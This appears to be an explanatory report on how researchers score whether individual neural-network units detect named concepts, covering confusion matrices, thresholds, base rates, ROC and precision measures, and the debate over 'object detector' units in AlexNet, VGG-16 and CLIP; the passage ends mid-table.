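# When a neuron fires and people see nothing: comparing unit activation with human recognition

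## How a unit's firing is compared with what people recognise

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the details of that arithmetic, so the people who build a network do not know in advance what any one part will respond to. Interpretability researchers try to find out, often by studying one unit at a time. A unit is a part of the network that produces a single number, called its activation, for a given input.

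The simplest unit is one neuron. A convolutional channel, common in image networks, applies the same small filter at every position in a picture and produces a grid of numbers, which researchers usually reduce to one value, such as the maximum. A sparse autoencoder feature is a unit in a second network, which researchers train to split the first network's activations into parts that are rarely active. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that takes the network's input and returns one number, which covers all three.

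Researchers give units names such as "lighthouse" because an activation value such as 39 is meaningless to a reader by itself. They typically rank a large set of inputs by activation and name the unit after what people see in the top few. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the aim as approximating, in terms a person can follow, how the unit turns inputs into activations, in the hope that this understanding makes models safer and more reliable. By that standard, a good name has to account for both the inputs that produce a high activation and those that do not, but the top few inputs are evidence only about the first group. If the ten strongest images all show lighthouses, many other lighthouses may still have produced no response, and many chimneys and church towers may rank slightly lower.

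### The unit as a detector

Researchers treat the unit as a detector for a concept. They pick an activation threshold and count the unit as firing on every input whose activation is above it. Then they sort the inputs by whether the unit fired and whether the input contains the concept. The counts form a two-by-two table called a confusion matrix.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
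| Unit fires | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| Unit does not fire | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

Five quantities follow from the four counts:

- True positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of inputs with the concept on which the unit fires. Other names for it are hit rate, sensitivity and recall.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of inputs without the concept on which the unit fires.
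- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of firings that land on the concept.
- False discovery proportion = FP / (TP + FP), which is one minus precision.
- Informedness = true positive rate − false positive rate.

The true and false positive rates divide by column totals, while precision divides by a row total, and most of the confusion in this field comes from that difference.

Informedness is the least familiar of the five. Powers (2020), who named the measure, interprets it in *Evaluation* as the probability that a prediction is informed and not a guess. A unit that fires at random scores zero however often it fires, and a perfect detector scores one. Accuracy, the share of all inputs in the two correct cells, has no fixed score for random firing, and a unit that never fires is right on nearly every input when the concept is rare.

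### One unit at two thresholds

Suppose 100 images in a set of 100,000 show a lighthouse. At a low threshold, the unit fires on 90 of the lighthouses and on 5% of the other images, or about 5,000. At a high threshold, it fires on 20 lighthouses and 5 other images. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 20 |
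| False positives | 4,995 | 5 |
| False negatives | 10 | 80 |
| True negatives | 94,905 | 99,895 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.005% |
| Informedness | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 80% |
| False discovery proportion | 98.2% | 20% |

At the low threshold, the unit has excellent informedness but very poor precision. It fires on nine lighthouses in ten, but about 98 of every 100 firings occur when no lighthouse is present. At the high threshold, a firing is good evidence of a lighthouse, but the unit misses four lighthouses in five. Reporting only one measure or one threshold can therefore make the same unit look like a success or a failure as a lighthouse detector.

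The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from signal processing that physiologists also apply to biological neurons, shows a unit's performance at every threshold. Its vertical axis is the true positive rate and its horizontal axis is the false positive rate. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the unit never fires, to the top right, where it is so low that the unit always fires. The curve of a unit that fires at random follows the diagonal, and a point's height above the diagonal is its informedness. The lighthouse unit's curve passes through (0.00005, 0.20) at its high threshold and (0.05, 0.90) at its low one. The first point is almost on the vertical axis, and the second is close to the top left corner, where a perfect detector would be.

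The area under the curve, or AUC, compresses the whole curve into one number. It also has a direct meaning. Draw one image with the concept and one without, both at random, and write a⁺ and a⁻ for their activations:

AUC = P(a⁺ > a⁻) + ½ P(a⁺ = a⁻)

An AUC of 0.5 means performance at chance, and 1 means perfect separation. For a detector with a single threshold, Powers gives the area as (true positive rate − false positive rate + 1) / 2, which is 0.925 at the low threshold and 0.60 at the high one. Drawing the ROC curve as straight lines through both points gives an area of 0.93, so the unit is very good by this measure.

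### The base rate

The ROC curve does not depend on how rare lighthouses are. Precision does, and heavily. The share of all inputs that contain the concept is the base rate, here 0.1%. If c stands for the number of inputs without the concept for each input with it, then in Powers's formulation

precision = true positive rate / (true positive rate + c × false positive rate)

With c = 999, or one lighthouse image in a thousand, the low threshold gives a precision of 0.90 / (0.90 + 49.95), or 1.8%. With the same unit and threshold, precision rises to 15% if one image in a hundred shows a lighthouse, 67% if one in ten does, and 95% if one in two does. So a researcher who tests the unit on a half-and-half set will report a much higher precision than the unit has on ordinary images.

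Before the unit fires, the odds of a lighthouse are 1 to 999. A firing at the low threshold multiplies those odds by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. That is strong evidence, but at 18 to 999 a lighthouse is still unlikely. A firing at the high threshold multiplies the starting odds by about 4,000, which raises them to about 4 to 1.

Real test sets can have base rates close to one in a thousand. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on 721,536 photographs, of which 1,241, or about one in 580, showed monarch butterflies. With concepts this rare, some common ways of setting the threshold limit precision however good the unit is. Oikarinen and colleagues describe one that counts a fixed top share of activations as firing, and give the top 5% as an example. In the lighthouse set, this would produce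 5,000 firings for only 100 lighthouses, so even a flawless unit could not exceed a precision of 2%.

The same imbalance makes ROC plots easy to misread. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that these plots can deceive when negatives greatly outnumber positives, because readers take a low false positive rate as a sign of reliability. They recommend plotting precision against recall. The low threshold, which is near the ideal corner of the ROC plot, is just above the bottom of the precision-recall plot. Both plots are accurate, but the ROC curve is the better guide to whether the unit separates the two kinds of image at all, and precision is the better guide to how often a firing is correct on a particular set of them.

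### People as the truth, people as a second detector

In the table, we assumed that someone knows which images contain a lighthouse. In practice, this is usually a group of people, who can play either of two roles.

Human labels may serve as the ground truth for judging a unit. Annotators record whether the concept is present in each input. Oikarinen and colleagues express the human judgement as the fraction of raters who agree that the concept is present, and in their account of crowdsourced studies they round it to "yes" at one half or more. When the labels are treated as ground truth, a unit that fires on an image not labelled with the concept is wrong by definition.

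People may also serve as a second detector. The table's columns then mean "people report the concept" and "people do not", and the cell where the unit fires and people see nothing contains disagreements, in which the unit, the people or neither may be at fault. People have this role when they view synthesised images. When an optimisation procedure generates an image to activate a unit as strongly as possible, no real lighthouse was photographed, so there is nothing beyond the viewers' own reports to check them against.

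Which side is treated as the truth also affects the arithmetic. If neither is, there is no reason to divide by the column totals rather than the row totals. Powers defines markedness as the counterpart to informedness in the other direction. It equals precision plus the share of non-firings that lack the concept, minus one. He argues that both measures are meaningful when the table compares two judges. Their geometric mean is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of yes/no answers. For the lighthouse unit, that correlation is 0.12 at the low threshold and 0.40 at the high one, whereas informedness is higher at the low threshold.

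### Ways of asking people what they see

"People recognise nothing" can mean several different things, depending on what the experimenter asked.

Free naming is the most demanding test. Viewers see an image, or a panel of images, and type what is in it, and the experimenter then decides which answers agree. Gale and colleagues showed viewers panels of synthesised images and first asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Those who said yes then had to name it. The researchers accepted "beer", "glass" and "drink" as the same answer, and as a match for the network's category of wine glass. That was sensible, but a stricter rule would have lowered the agreement. They had also trained viewers to answer "no" when a panel shared only a colour, shape or texture. A "no" in such a study therefore means that people saw no common object, though they may still have seen one of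 these other shared features.

A yes/no question about a concept the experimenter has already named is easier, since viewers need only confirm it. In a rating task, viewers give a degree, say from 1 to 6, which carries more information. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that each boundary between neighbouring ratings acts as a separate threshold, so a six-step scale gives five points on the viewers' own ROC curve. In a forced choice, people must pick among fixed options, for instance which of two images contains the lighthouse. If they choose without favouring either position, their share of correct answers estimates the same quantity as an AUC, which makes this the easiest human result to compare with a unit's.

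These methods can give different answers for the same person and the same image, because people, like units, have a threshold. Psychologists who use signal detection theory assume that each stimulus produces some inner quantity, such as a feeling of familiarity, and that the person says yes when it exceeds a criterion. Lowering the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the inner quantity follows a bell curve both with and without a signal, and the two curves are two standard deviations apart. With a low criterion, the person says yes on 93% of trials with a signal (hits) and 31% of trials without one (false alarms). Raising the criterion by one and a half standard deviations changes these rates to 50% and 2%. The person's eyesight is the same, but informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, drops from 0.62 to 0.48. Stanislaw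 and Todorov warn that this subtraction does not remove the effect of the criterion.

The usual remedy is to measure sensitivity and bias separately. Let z convert a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve, H be the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

This c is unrelated to the class ratio above. A positive value means reluctance to say yes. If both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, d′ does not change when the criterion moves. That assumption often fails for units. One AlexNet unit in the study by Gale and colleagues had an activation of exactly zero on nearly 597,000 photographs, so its activations are far from bell-shaped. The AUC does not need this assumption and is safer for such units.

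People who say they noticed nothing unusual can still do better than chance at locating an object they were shown. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) studied people who were judging the lengths of two lines when an unexpected red line appeared at the side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The experimenters then told these people that there had been a line and made them choose left or right. They chose correctly 63.6% of the time, against 50% by guessing. In a later experiment, the researchers also asked people who had been shown no extra shape whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 7% of them said yes, against 71% of those who had been shown one, which gives a bias of 0.45 towards "no".

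These results hold for groups, but each person contributed a single critical trial, so the data cannot show that any one person saw more than they reported. The viewers were also distracted, whereas people in interpretability studies generally know what to look at. The narrower lesson that carries over is that a "no" to a yes/no question is weak evidence that a person picked up nothing. Forced answers have biases too. When Nartker and colleagues asked for the line's colour, people leaned towards "blue".

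When people supply the labels, their criterion for saying yes affects the unit's score even if the network stays the same. Suppose annotators recognise all 100 lighthouses in the lighthouse set but also say yes to 1% of the other images, independently of what the unit does. This adds 999 labels. The low-threshold unit now fires on about 140 of the 1,099 images labelled as lighthouses, and its true positive rate falls from 90% to 13%. If more reluctant annotators instead overlook 30 of the real lighthouses at random and make no other mistakes, the true positive rate barely changes, but precision at the high threshold drops from 80% to about 56% because some correct firings now count as false.

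### Which side is the prediction?

The last difficulty is that papers can use the same terms in opposite ways. Everything above treats the unit as the detector and the concept as the truth. A paper can instead treat the unit's firing as the truth and test how well the description "lighthouse" predicts it. This swaps false positives with false negatives, and precision with recall. Such a paper would report a precision of 90% and a recall of 1.8% for "lighthouse" at the low threshold.

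Oikarinen and colleagues use this second convention, which they call simulation, and refer to the first as classification. They regard the choice as arbitrary and note that the literature is divided, so definitions of precision conflict. Many researchers show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and count how many fit its name. That count is recall under simulation but precision under classification. The AUC also depends on the convention, and the area defined above, with the activation as the predictor, is what Oikarinen and colleagues call "inverse AUC".

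Gale and colleagues define "false alarm rate" as the false positive rate, but report values above 99% for their most selective units. One of those units has an informedness of 0.91, which is impossible unless its false positive rate is 9% or less. The 99% is the share of firings that were wrong, which is called the false discovery proportion.

From here on, this report treats the unit as the detector, whichever convention a paper uses. The true positive rate is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the unit fires, and precision is the share of the unit's firings in which the concept is present. When human reports are used to judge whether the concept is present, the table's rows still show whether the unit fired, and its columns show whether people reported the concept.

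## Labelled photographs: do "object detector" units detect objects?

Labelled photographs provide the most direct test of whether a unit detects the object it is named after. ImageNet, a collection used to train many image classifiers, gives each photograph one of 1,000 class labels, so a researcher can show a network every picture and count how often a supposed butterfly unit fires on butterflies. Gale and colleagues did this in 2020 and concluded that AlexNet's hidden layers, those between its input and output, contain no object detectors. Other groups had already reported many such detectors in networks of the same kind. The two sides disagree more about how to score the units than about how the units behave.

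### Where the name came from

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained an AlexNet network on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They compared it with a network of the same design trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they took the 60 images with the highest activation and cut each one down to the region that activated the unit. Paid online workers then named what the 60 regions had in common and marked those that did not fit. The share that fitted was the unit's precision, and about 60% of the units in each layer scored above the researchers' cut-off of 75%. In the last convolutional stage of the scene network, the researchers counted 141 of the 256 units as detecting objects, although the network had been trained without labels for objects such as beds or lamps.

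Top-60 precision describes only the very strongest responses. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used averages instead. Their index, which Gale and colleagues call class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), takes the class with the highest average activation, μ₁, and compares it with the average over all other classes, μ₀:

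CCMAS = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀)

A score of 0 means that the unit's average response is the same for every class, and 1 means that only one class activates it. At 0.5, the unit's average response to its preferred class is three times its average response to the rest, and at 0.9 it is 19 times.

Network Dissection is a third method, and it checks where in the picture a unit fires. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them down to the pixel. They set each unit's activation threshold so that it fired at 0.5% of all positions across the images. They then compared the firing region with the region that the label covers, using a score called intersection over union:

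IoU = area where the unit fires and the concept is present / area where at least one of these is true

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04, which is a low threshold in absolute terms. Suppose a unit's firing region and the buses in a set of images each cover 1,000 pixels. An overlap of 77 pixels gives an IoU of 77 / 1,923, or just over 0.04, so the unit counts as a bus detector with fewer than 8% of its firing pixels on a bus. That overlap is still well above chance, which would produce only 5 pixels if each region covered 0.5% of all pixels.

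Bau and colleagues had evidence that passing the 0.04 cut-off was meaningful. When they replaced AlexNet's units with random mixtures of the same units, which preserve all the layer's information, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They also report that changing the cut-off left the ranking of networks stable. That supports using the score to compare networks, but it does not show that a particular unit just above 0.04 is named correctly. Human raters accepted 71% of the method's names in the last convolutional layer, against 91% of names written by people, but this evidence is similarly limited because the raters saw only the 15 images that activated each unit most.

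### The same units under stricter measures

Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. This probably makes the units look better at detecting objects than they are, since it removes the pictures on which the network failed. They recorded 233 units in conv5, the last convolutional layer, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. The last two are fully connected layers, so each of their units takes input from the whole layer below. To approximate top-60 precision without human raters, they counted how many of the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly shared one ImageNet class.

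CCMAS made units look far more selective than the other measures did. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9, calculated over the top 100 images. Some units scored very high on one of these two measures and very low on the other.

| AlexNet unit | CCMAS | Precision, top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| fc7, unit 31 | 0.94 | 11% |
| fc6, unit 582 | 0.93 | 1% |
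| fc7, unit 255 | 0.90 | 97% |
| fc6, unit 1199 | 0.92 | 95% |

The discrepancy arises because these units output exactly zero for many photographs. The average over the other classes is then tiny, so a modest average for one class produces a high ratio. Gale and colleagues give the example of an invented unit that responds to only one image and has a perfect CCMAS of 1. A unit can also score high for more than one class. Unit 0 of fc7 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activate it most strongly is the orangutan.

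At the other extreme, they looked for units that every image of a class activated more strongly than any image outside it, and found none in the hidden layers. A graded version of this test measures the share of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than any image from another class, which is the true positive rate at 100% precision. The best hidden unit, unit 255 of fc7, reached 8%, again for Monarch butterflies.

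The same measure also gives low scores to units that are detectors by design. An earlier version of the study, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), also tested fc8, the output layer, where each unit is trained to recognise one class. The goldfinch unit scored 8.4%, and the layer averaged about 5%. The goldfinch score reached 95.2% only after the network's final step, which converts each output into a probability relative to the others. The 2019 paper accepts that the measure is too narrow, because nearly all goldfinches activate the unit more than most other images do. A score of 8% therefore doesn't by itself show that a hidden unit is not a detector.

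### The Monarch butterfly unit

Unit 1199 of fc6 is the study's main example. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so it passes the 75% test easily. The set contains 1,241 Monarchs in all. Those counts fix the whole confusion matrix, which the paper does not print:

| Threshold at the top 60 | Monarch | Not a Monarch |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 59 | 1 |
| Unit does not fire | 1,182 | 720,294 |

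Calculated from this table, precision is 98.3%, the true positive rate is 4.8%, the false positive rate is about 0.00014% and informedness is 0.05. Gale and colleagues stress that the unit catches only 59 of 1,241 Monarchs at this threshold. But the unit fires only 60 times at this threshold, and a perfect Monarch detector with 60 firings would catch 60 of 1,241, which is also 4.8%. The low true positive rate results from the choice of threshold, so we can learn almost nothing about the unit from it.

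Better evidence against the name comes from the Monarchs further down the ranking. They occur at every level of activation, from the maximum of 95 down to zero, with an average of 39.2. The activation is exactly zero for 72 of them, or 5.8%, and zero is the most common value for Monarchs, according to the 2019 paper. The zero-activation examples in the paper are plainly Monarchs to a human viewer. No threshold above zero can therefore give this unit a true positive rate higher than 94.2%.

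The unit's average activation is 39.2 for Monarch images, and its CCMAS of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for all other images. There are 580 other images for every Monarch, so about 96% of the unit's total activation comes from photographs of something else.

### Can the false alarm rate be 99%?

Gale and colleagues also searched for the class and threshold that gave each unit its highest informedness. Unit 1199 reached 0.82, and the best unit, 3290, reached 0.91, also for Monarchs. They report a "false alarm rate" of over 99% for both units at these thresholds and treat this as a main reason to reject the detector label.

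As explained earlier, this must be a false discovery proportion, although they define it as the false positive rate. Their false alarm rate of 0.02 for unit 1199 at the top-60 threshold confirms this, since 1 wrong firing out of 60 rounds to 0.02.

Even as a false discovery proportion, "over 99%" is slightly too high. The following check uses the paper's counts but does not appear in it. The worst case for unit 3290 is that it fires on all 1,241 Monarchs and on 9% of the 720,295 other photographs, or about 64,827:

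64,827 / (64,827 + 1,241) = 98.1%

If the true positive rate were lower, the false positive rate would have to be lower too, which would reduce this proportion. Rounding in the 0.91 could raise the ceiling only to 98.2%. For unit 1199, the 72 Monarch photographs with zero activation limit the true positive rate to 94.2%, so the false positive rate is at most about 12% and the false discovery proportion at most about 98.7%.

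The accepted manuscript of the journal version, in *Vision Research*, does not resolve the problem. Gale and colleagues label the relevant plot "false alarm proportion", which is closer to what they measured, but they keep the old definition and the claim of over 99%. The appendix tables list precision, CCMAS and average activations, but not false alarm counts.

Correctly stated, the finding is that roughly 98 of every 100 firings may be wrong at the threshold with the best informedness. That is still poor, but mostly because Monarchs are rare in ImageNet. On a set with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, unit 3290 would have a precision of at least 91.7% at the same threshold. The unit separates Monarchs from other images very well, but a firing at that threshold is weak evidence of a Monarch in ImageNet as a whole.

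### Bus units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet

AlexNet dates from 2012, and Gale and colleagues wanted to know whether somewhat later classifiers did better. They chose VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and took the units that *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the journal version of the Network Dissection study, had identified as bus detectors. Their test set had 100 photographs from each ImageNet class, 100,000 in all, of which 300 showed a school bus, trolleybus or minibus. Here are the units with the highest IoU or joint highest IoU for "bus" in each network, with precision again over the top 100 images:

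| Network and training set | IoU | Precision | CCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet objects | 0.11 | 0% | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet, Places scenes | 0.17 | 27% | 0.55 |
| VGG-16, Places scenes | 0.15 | 53% | 0.82 |

None of the 49 bus units in the appendix reached a precision of 60%, let alone 75%. The most precise, at 58%, had an IoU of only 0.08, which again shows that the scores are only loosely related.

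These results fit the name "object detector" less well than the Monarch results do, but they do not show that the units fail to respond to buses. A random choice of 100 images would contain a bus less than a third of the time, so 53 buses in the top 100 is about 180 times the chance level. The weakest-looking VGG-16 unit in the appendix, with an IoU of 0.04 and a precision of 8%, has an activation above zero on 93.7% of the buses and 22.3% of the other images, which gives an informedness of 0.71 with the threshold at zero. Some of the false positives may also contain buses, because ImageNet gives each picture a single label, so a street scene with a bus in the background can count as "not a bus".

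The proponents' own showpiece has a similar profile. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents unit 150 of a VGG-16 scene classifier as an airplane detector that emerged without airplane labels. With one threshold, the unit separates ImageNet's two airplane classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so this corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. If the unit's false positive and false negative rates are equal, its precision on a set with equal numbers of all 1,000 classes would be about 1.2%. Both of AlexNet's Monarch units have higher informedness, yet another group denies that they are detectors.

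Gale and colleagues concede that "in the end, this is a terminological point". Their strict standard requires a detector to separate a class perfectly. A unit meets their moderate standard if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, which means that the true positive rate and precision both exceed 50%. Unit 1199 fails on the true positive rate at the top-60 threshold and on precision at the threshold with the best informedness. Gale and colleagues accept that someone could defend an even lower standard, but they hold that the word "detector" implies more than these units achieve.

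### Removing a unit

Researchers can also ablate a unit, forcing its output to zero to see what the network can no longer do. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's CCMAS poorly predicted how much ablating it reduced the network's performance. In ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, removing highly selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones. In a smaller network, removing more selective channels tended to do less harm (a rank correlation of −0.43). They warned that interpretability methods built on highly selective units might mislead.

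Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing units with higher class selectivity tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-hit class.

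Picking the worst-hit class out of 365 will always turn up some loss by luck, especially with 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this well by also removing random directions, each a mixture of many units, and found a smaller loss in the worst-hit class. What a unit responds to is related, but only loosely, to which class depends on it. A unit's selectivity or its match to labelled concepts predicted the worst-hit class 38% to 39% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes.

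Bau and colleagues extended the argument to groups of units in 2020. In their VGG-16 scene classifier, the four units that mattered most for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy over all scene classes fell only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%.

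Ablation shows that the network uses these units, which matters for understanding its decisions, but it does not measure how often a unit fires on the wrong thing. Removing a unit that responds to snow will make the network worse at recognising ski resorts, even though the unit does not detect ski resorts. Gale and colleagues similarly accept that a unit such as 1199 responds to features more common in Monarchs than elsewhere, but say that this falls short of detecting Monarchs.

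The ablation results also come mainly from convolutional layers, whereas the Monarch units are in fully connected layers, where ablation may have different effects. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that such deletions improve classification. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) instead used a penalty during training to lower class selectivity, and they question whether networks need such selectivity.

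### When the label names the wrong thing

Perhaps the units detect something consistent that has no ImageNet label. This would explain why human raters found a common theme in most units' top images, yet in the 2019 paper an average of only 9.6% of a unit's top 100 images came from one class in conv5, 12.1% in fc6 and 15.4% in fc7. The raters saw cropped regions and could answer "blue", "wood" or "leg". The ImageNet test used whole photographs and accepted only the 1,000 class names, so a unit that responded perfectly to legs would score badly on it.

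One unit in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues responds to trade signs on a white background, and removing it makes the network worse at recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. If the unit were scored as an ambulance detector, every tow truck with a suitable sign would produce a false positive. A unit may also respond to only one variety of an object. In the 2014 scene network, six units each respond to a particular type of lamp. Any one of them would miss most lamps, so a low true positive rate for "lamp" would reflect both how broad the word is and how reliable the unit is.

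Human names do not establish what a unit detects either. For one unit in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, Network Dissection gave the label "crosswalk", while a person had written "horizontal lines". Both fit the images that activate the unit most, but only a detector of horizontal lines should respond to a picture of window blinds. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find a concept missing from their labelled images.

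This defence is reasonable, but it could be made for any unit, since someone can always describe whatever the images that activate it have in common. A researcher can test it by fixing the description in advance and labelling new images for it. For the Monarch unit, a description such as "orange wings with black veins" would have to explain both why some recognisable Monarchs produce zero activation and why other photographs activate the unit. Gale and colleagues do not identify the feature. Until someone does, the evidence supports only the claim that the unit's very strongest responses are nearly always to Monarchs, which is narrower than the name "Monarch detector" suggests.

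### Later networks

AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are old image-recognition networks, and error rates for their neurons may not hold for other designs. Relevant later work mostly tested what units do, without repeating the full count of hits and false alarms. In ResNet-18, a newer design, Zhou, Sun and colleagues again found that single units mattered more to particular classes than random directions did.

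Gale and colleagues suggested that image generators might contain more selective units. In 2020, Bau and colleagues examined a generator trained to produce pictures of kitchens. A threshold on one unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, though some pictures had windows when the unit did not activate. In a generator trained on churches, removing 20 tree units erased more than half of the tree area from the pictures.

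Researchers have also looked beyond neurons, to sparse autoencoder features and, as Oikarinen and colleagues note, to directions in a layer's activations. We can't judge those features or directions by a poor score for unit 1199, a neuron that nobody trained to be interpretable.

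## How the threshold changes what a firing means

Researchers usually name a unit after the images that activate it most, but most of its firings are far weaker. The weaker firings may occur in response to the same concept, a related one, or nothing that people can name. Researchers can only find out by examining images from the unit's whole activation range.

### Labelling images at every activation level

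In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten units that respond to curved lines in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. They chose one, 3b:379, for detailed labelling. This unit's output passes through a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Its value before the ReLU averages about −200, so it fires in only 11% of cases, and its strong activations are exponentially rarer than its weak ones.

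Strong activations are so rare that a random sample would contain almost none. The researchers instead divided the range of activations into bins and drew the same number of images from each. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups: curves at roughly the unit's preferred angle, imperfect curves (for example, too flat), curves more than 45 degrees off that angle, and images with no curve.

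The share of curves rose with activation. The strongest activations came from clear curves, and weak ones came from imperfect curves. Before the ReLU, values near zero tended to come from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves facing other directions.

Even so, many images that activated the unit were in neither the curve nor the imperfect-curve group. When Cammarata and colleagues visualised what had activated the unit in those images, they found faint curves in many of them. Cammarata had struggled to spot these because looking at hundreds of curves had given him afterimages. The researchers conclude that the unit outperforms people in such cases. They may be right, but their visualisation combines the image with the unit's own connections, so it will tend to bring out curves in anything that activates a curve unit. Showing the images to fresh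 viewers who knew where to look would be a better test.

Sampling by bins shows how often a firing at a given level is correct, but it is poorly suited to measuring the true positive rate. To measure that rate, researchers must weight each bin by how common it is, so a few labelling mistakes in the most common bins can dominate the result, as the mistaken lighthouse labels did earlier. Cammarata and colleagues left out a precision-recall curve for this reason.

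Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total activation. Monarchs account for only about 4% of the Monarch unit's total, although curves are also much more common in photographs than Monarchs are.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar approach to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for units that respond to Donald Trump, regions of the world and mental health, then plotted the probability of each label at a given activation. Some units showed a distinct change between medium and strong activations, which a single threshold would hide.

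*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the Trump unit also fires, more weakly, for Mike Pence, Trump's first vice-president. "Trump" is too narrow a name for the unit unless the threshold is high enough to exclude Pence. The two men are obviously connected, whereas a polysemantic unit responds to unrelated concepts.

Sparse autoencoder features may have more consistent meanings across the activation range. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) presents five such features, one from each of five early layers, and describes all of them as quite interpretable at every activation level. It also reports new curve features at angles the original curve units did not cover. The evidence for consistency is a set of example images, and the paper does not claim to have tested systematically whether the five features are typical.

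### Naming a whole layer by Concept Induction

Labelling hundreds of images per unit is too slow for a whole layer. A group at Kansas State University automated much of the work. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, trained an image classifier, ResNet50V2, to distinguish ten kinds of scene in ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labels for the objects in them. They then named the 64 units in a layer near the output using a method called Concept Induction:

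1. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded each unit's maximum activation.
2. For each unit, they took the photographs that reached at least 80% of that maximum as positive examples and those at 20% or below as negative examples. They ignored everything in between.
3. A reasoning program searched about two million classes from Wikipedia for a description that fitted the objects in the positive examples but not those in the negative ones. A description could join two classes, as in "mountain, bushes".
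4. They searched Google Images for the description and ran most of the results through the network, keeping a fifth for a later statistical test.
5. They confirmed the name if the unit fired on at least 80% of these target images.

The program scores a description by its coverage, the share of positive and negative examples that it sorts correctly. Coverage is the same as accuracy, so it is nearly always high when negative examples far outnumber positive ones. For unit 58, "plank, casserole" had a coverage of 0.998, yet only 3.8% of the target images activated the unit, compared with 3.9% of images found with other labels. It is therefore essential to check descriptions on new images, and only 20 of the 64 units passed this check. Unit 1, named "cross walk", fired on 165 of 186 target images (89%) and on 29% of the others.

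Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, then asked how often units fire on images without the concept. They considered the top three descriptions for each unit, and counted firings above 0, 20, 40 and 60% of the unit's maximum. What they call target activation is the true positive rate, and non-target activation is the false positive rate. (The earlier paper's captions put its threshold at 80% of the maximum, but its figures match those that the follow-up gives for any activation above zero.)

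| Label and unit | Target, above 0 | Non-target, above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation, 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Building, 0 | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Buffet, 62 | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Open fireplace and coffee table, 41 | 88.5% | 16.4% | 4.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

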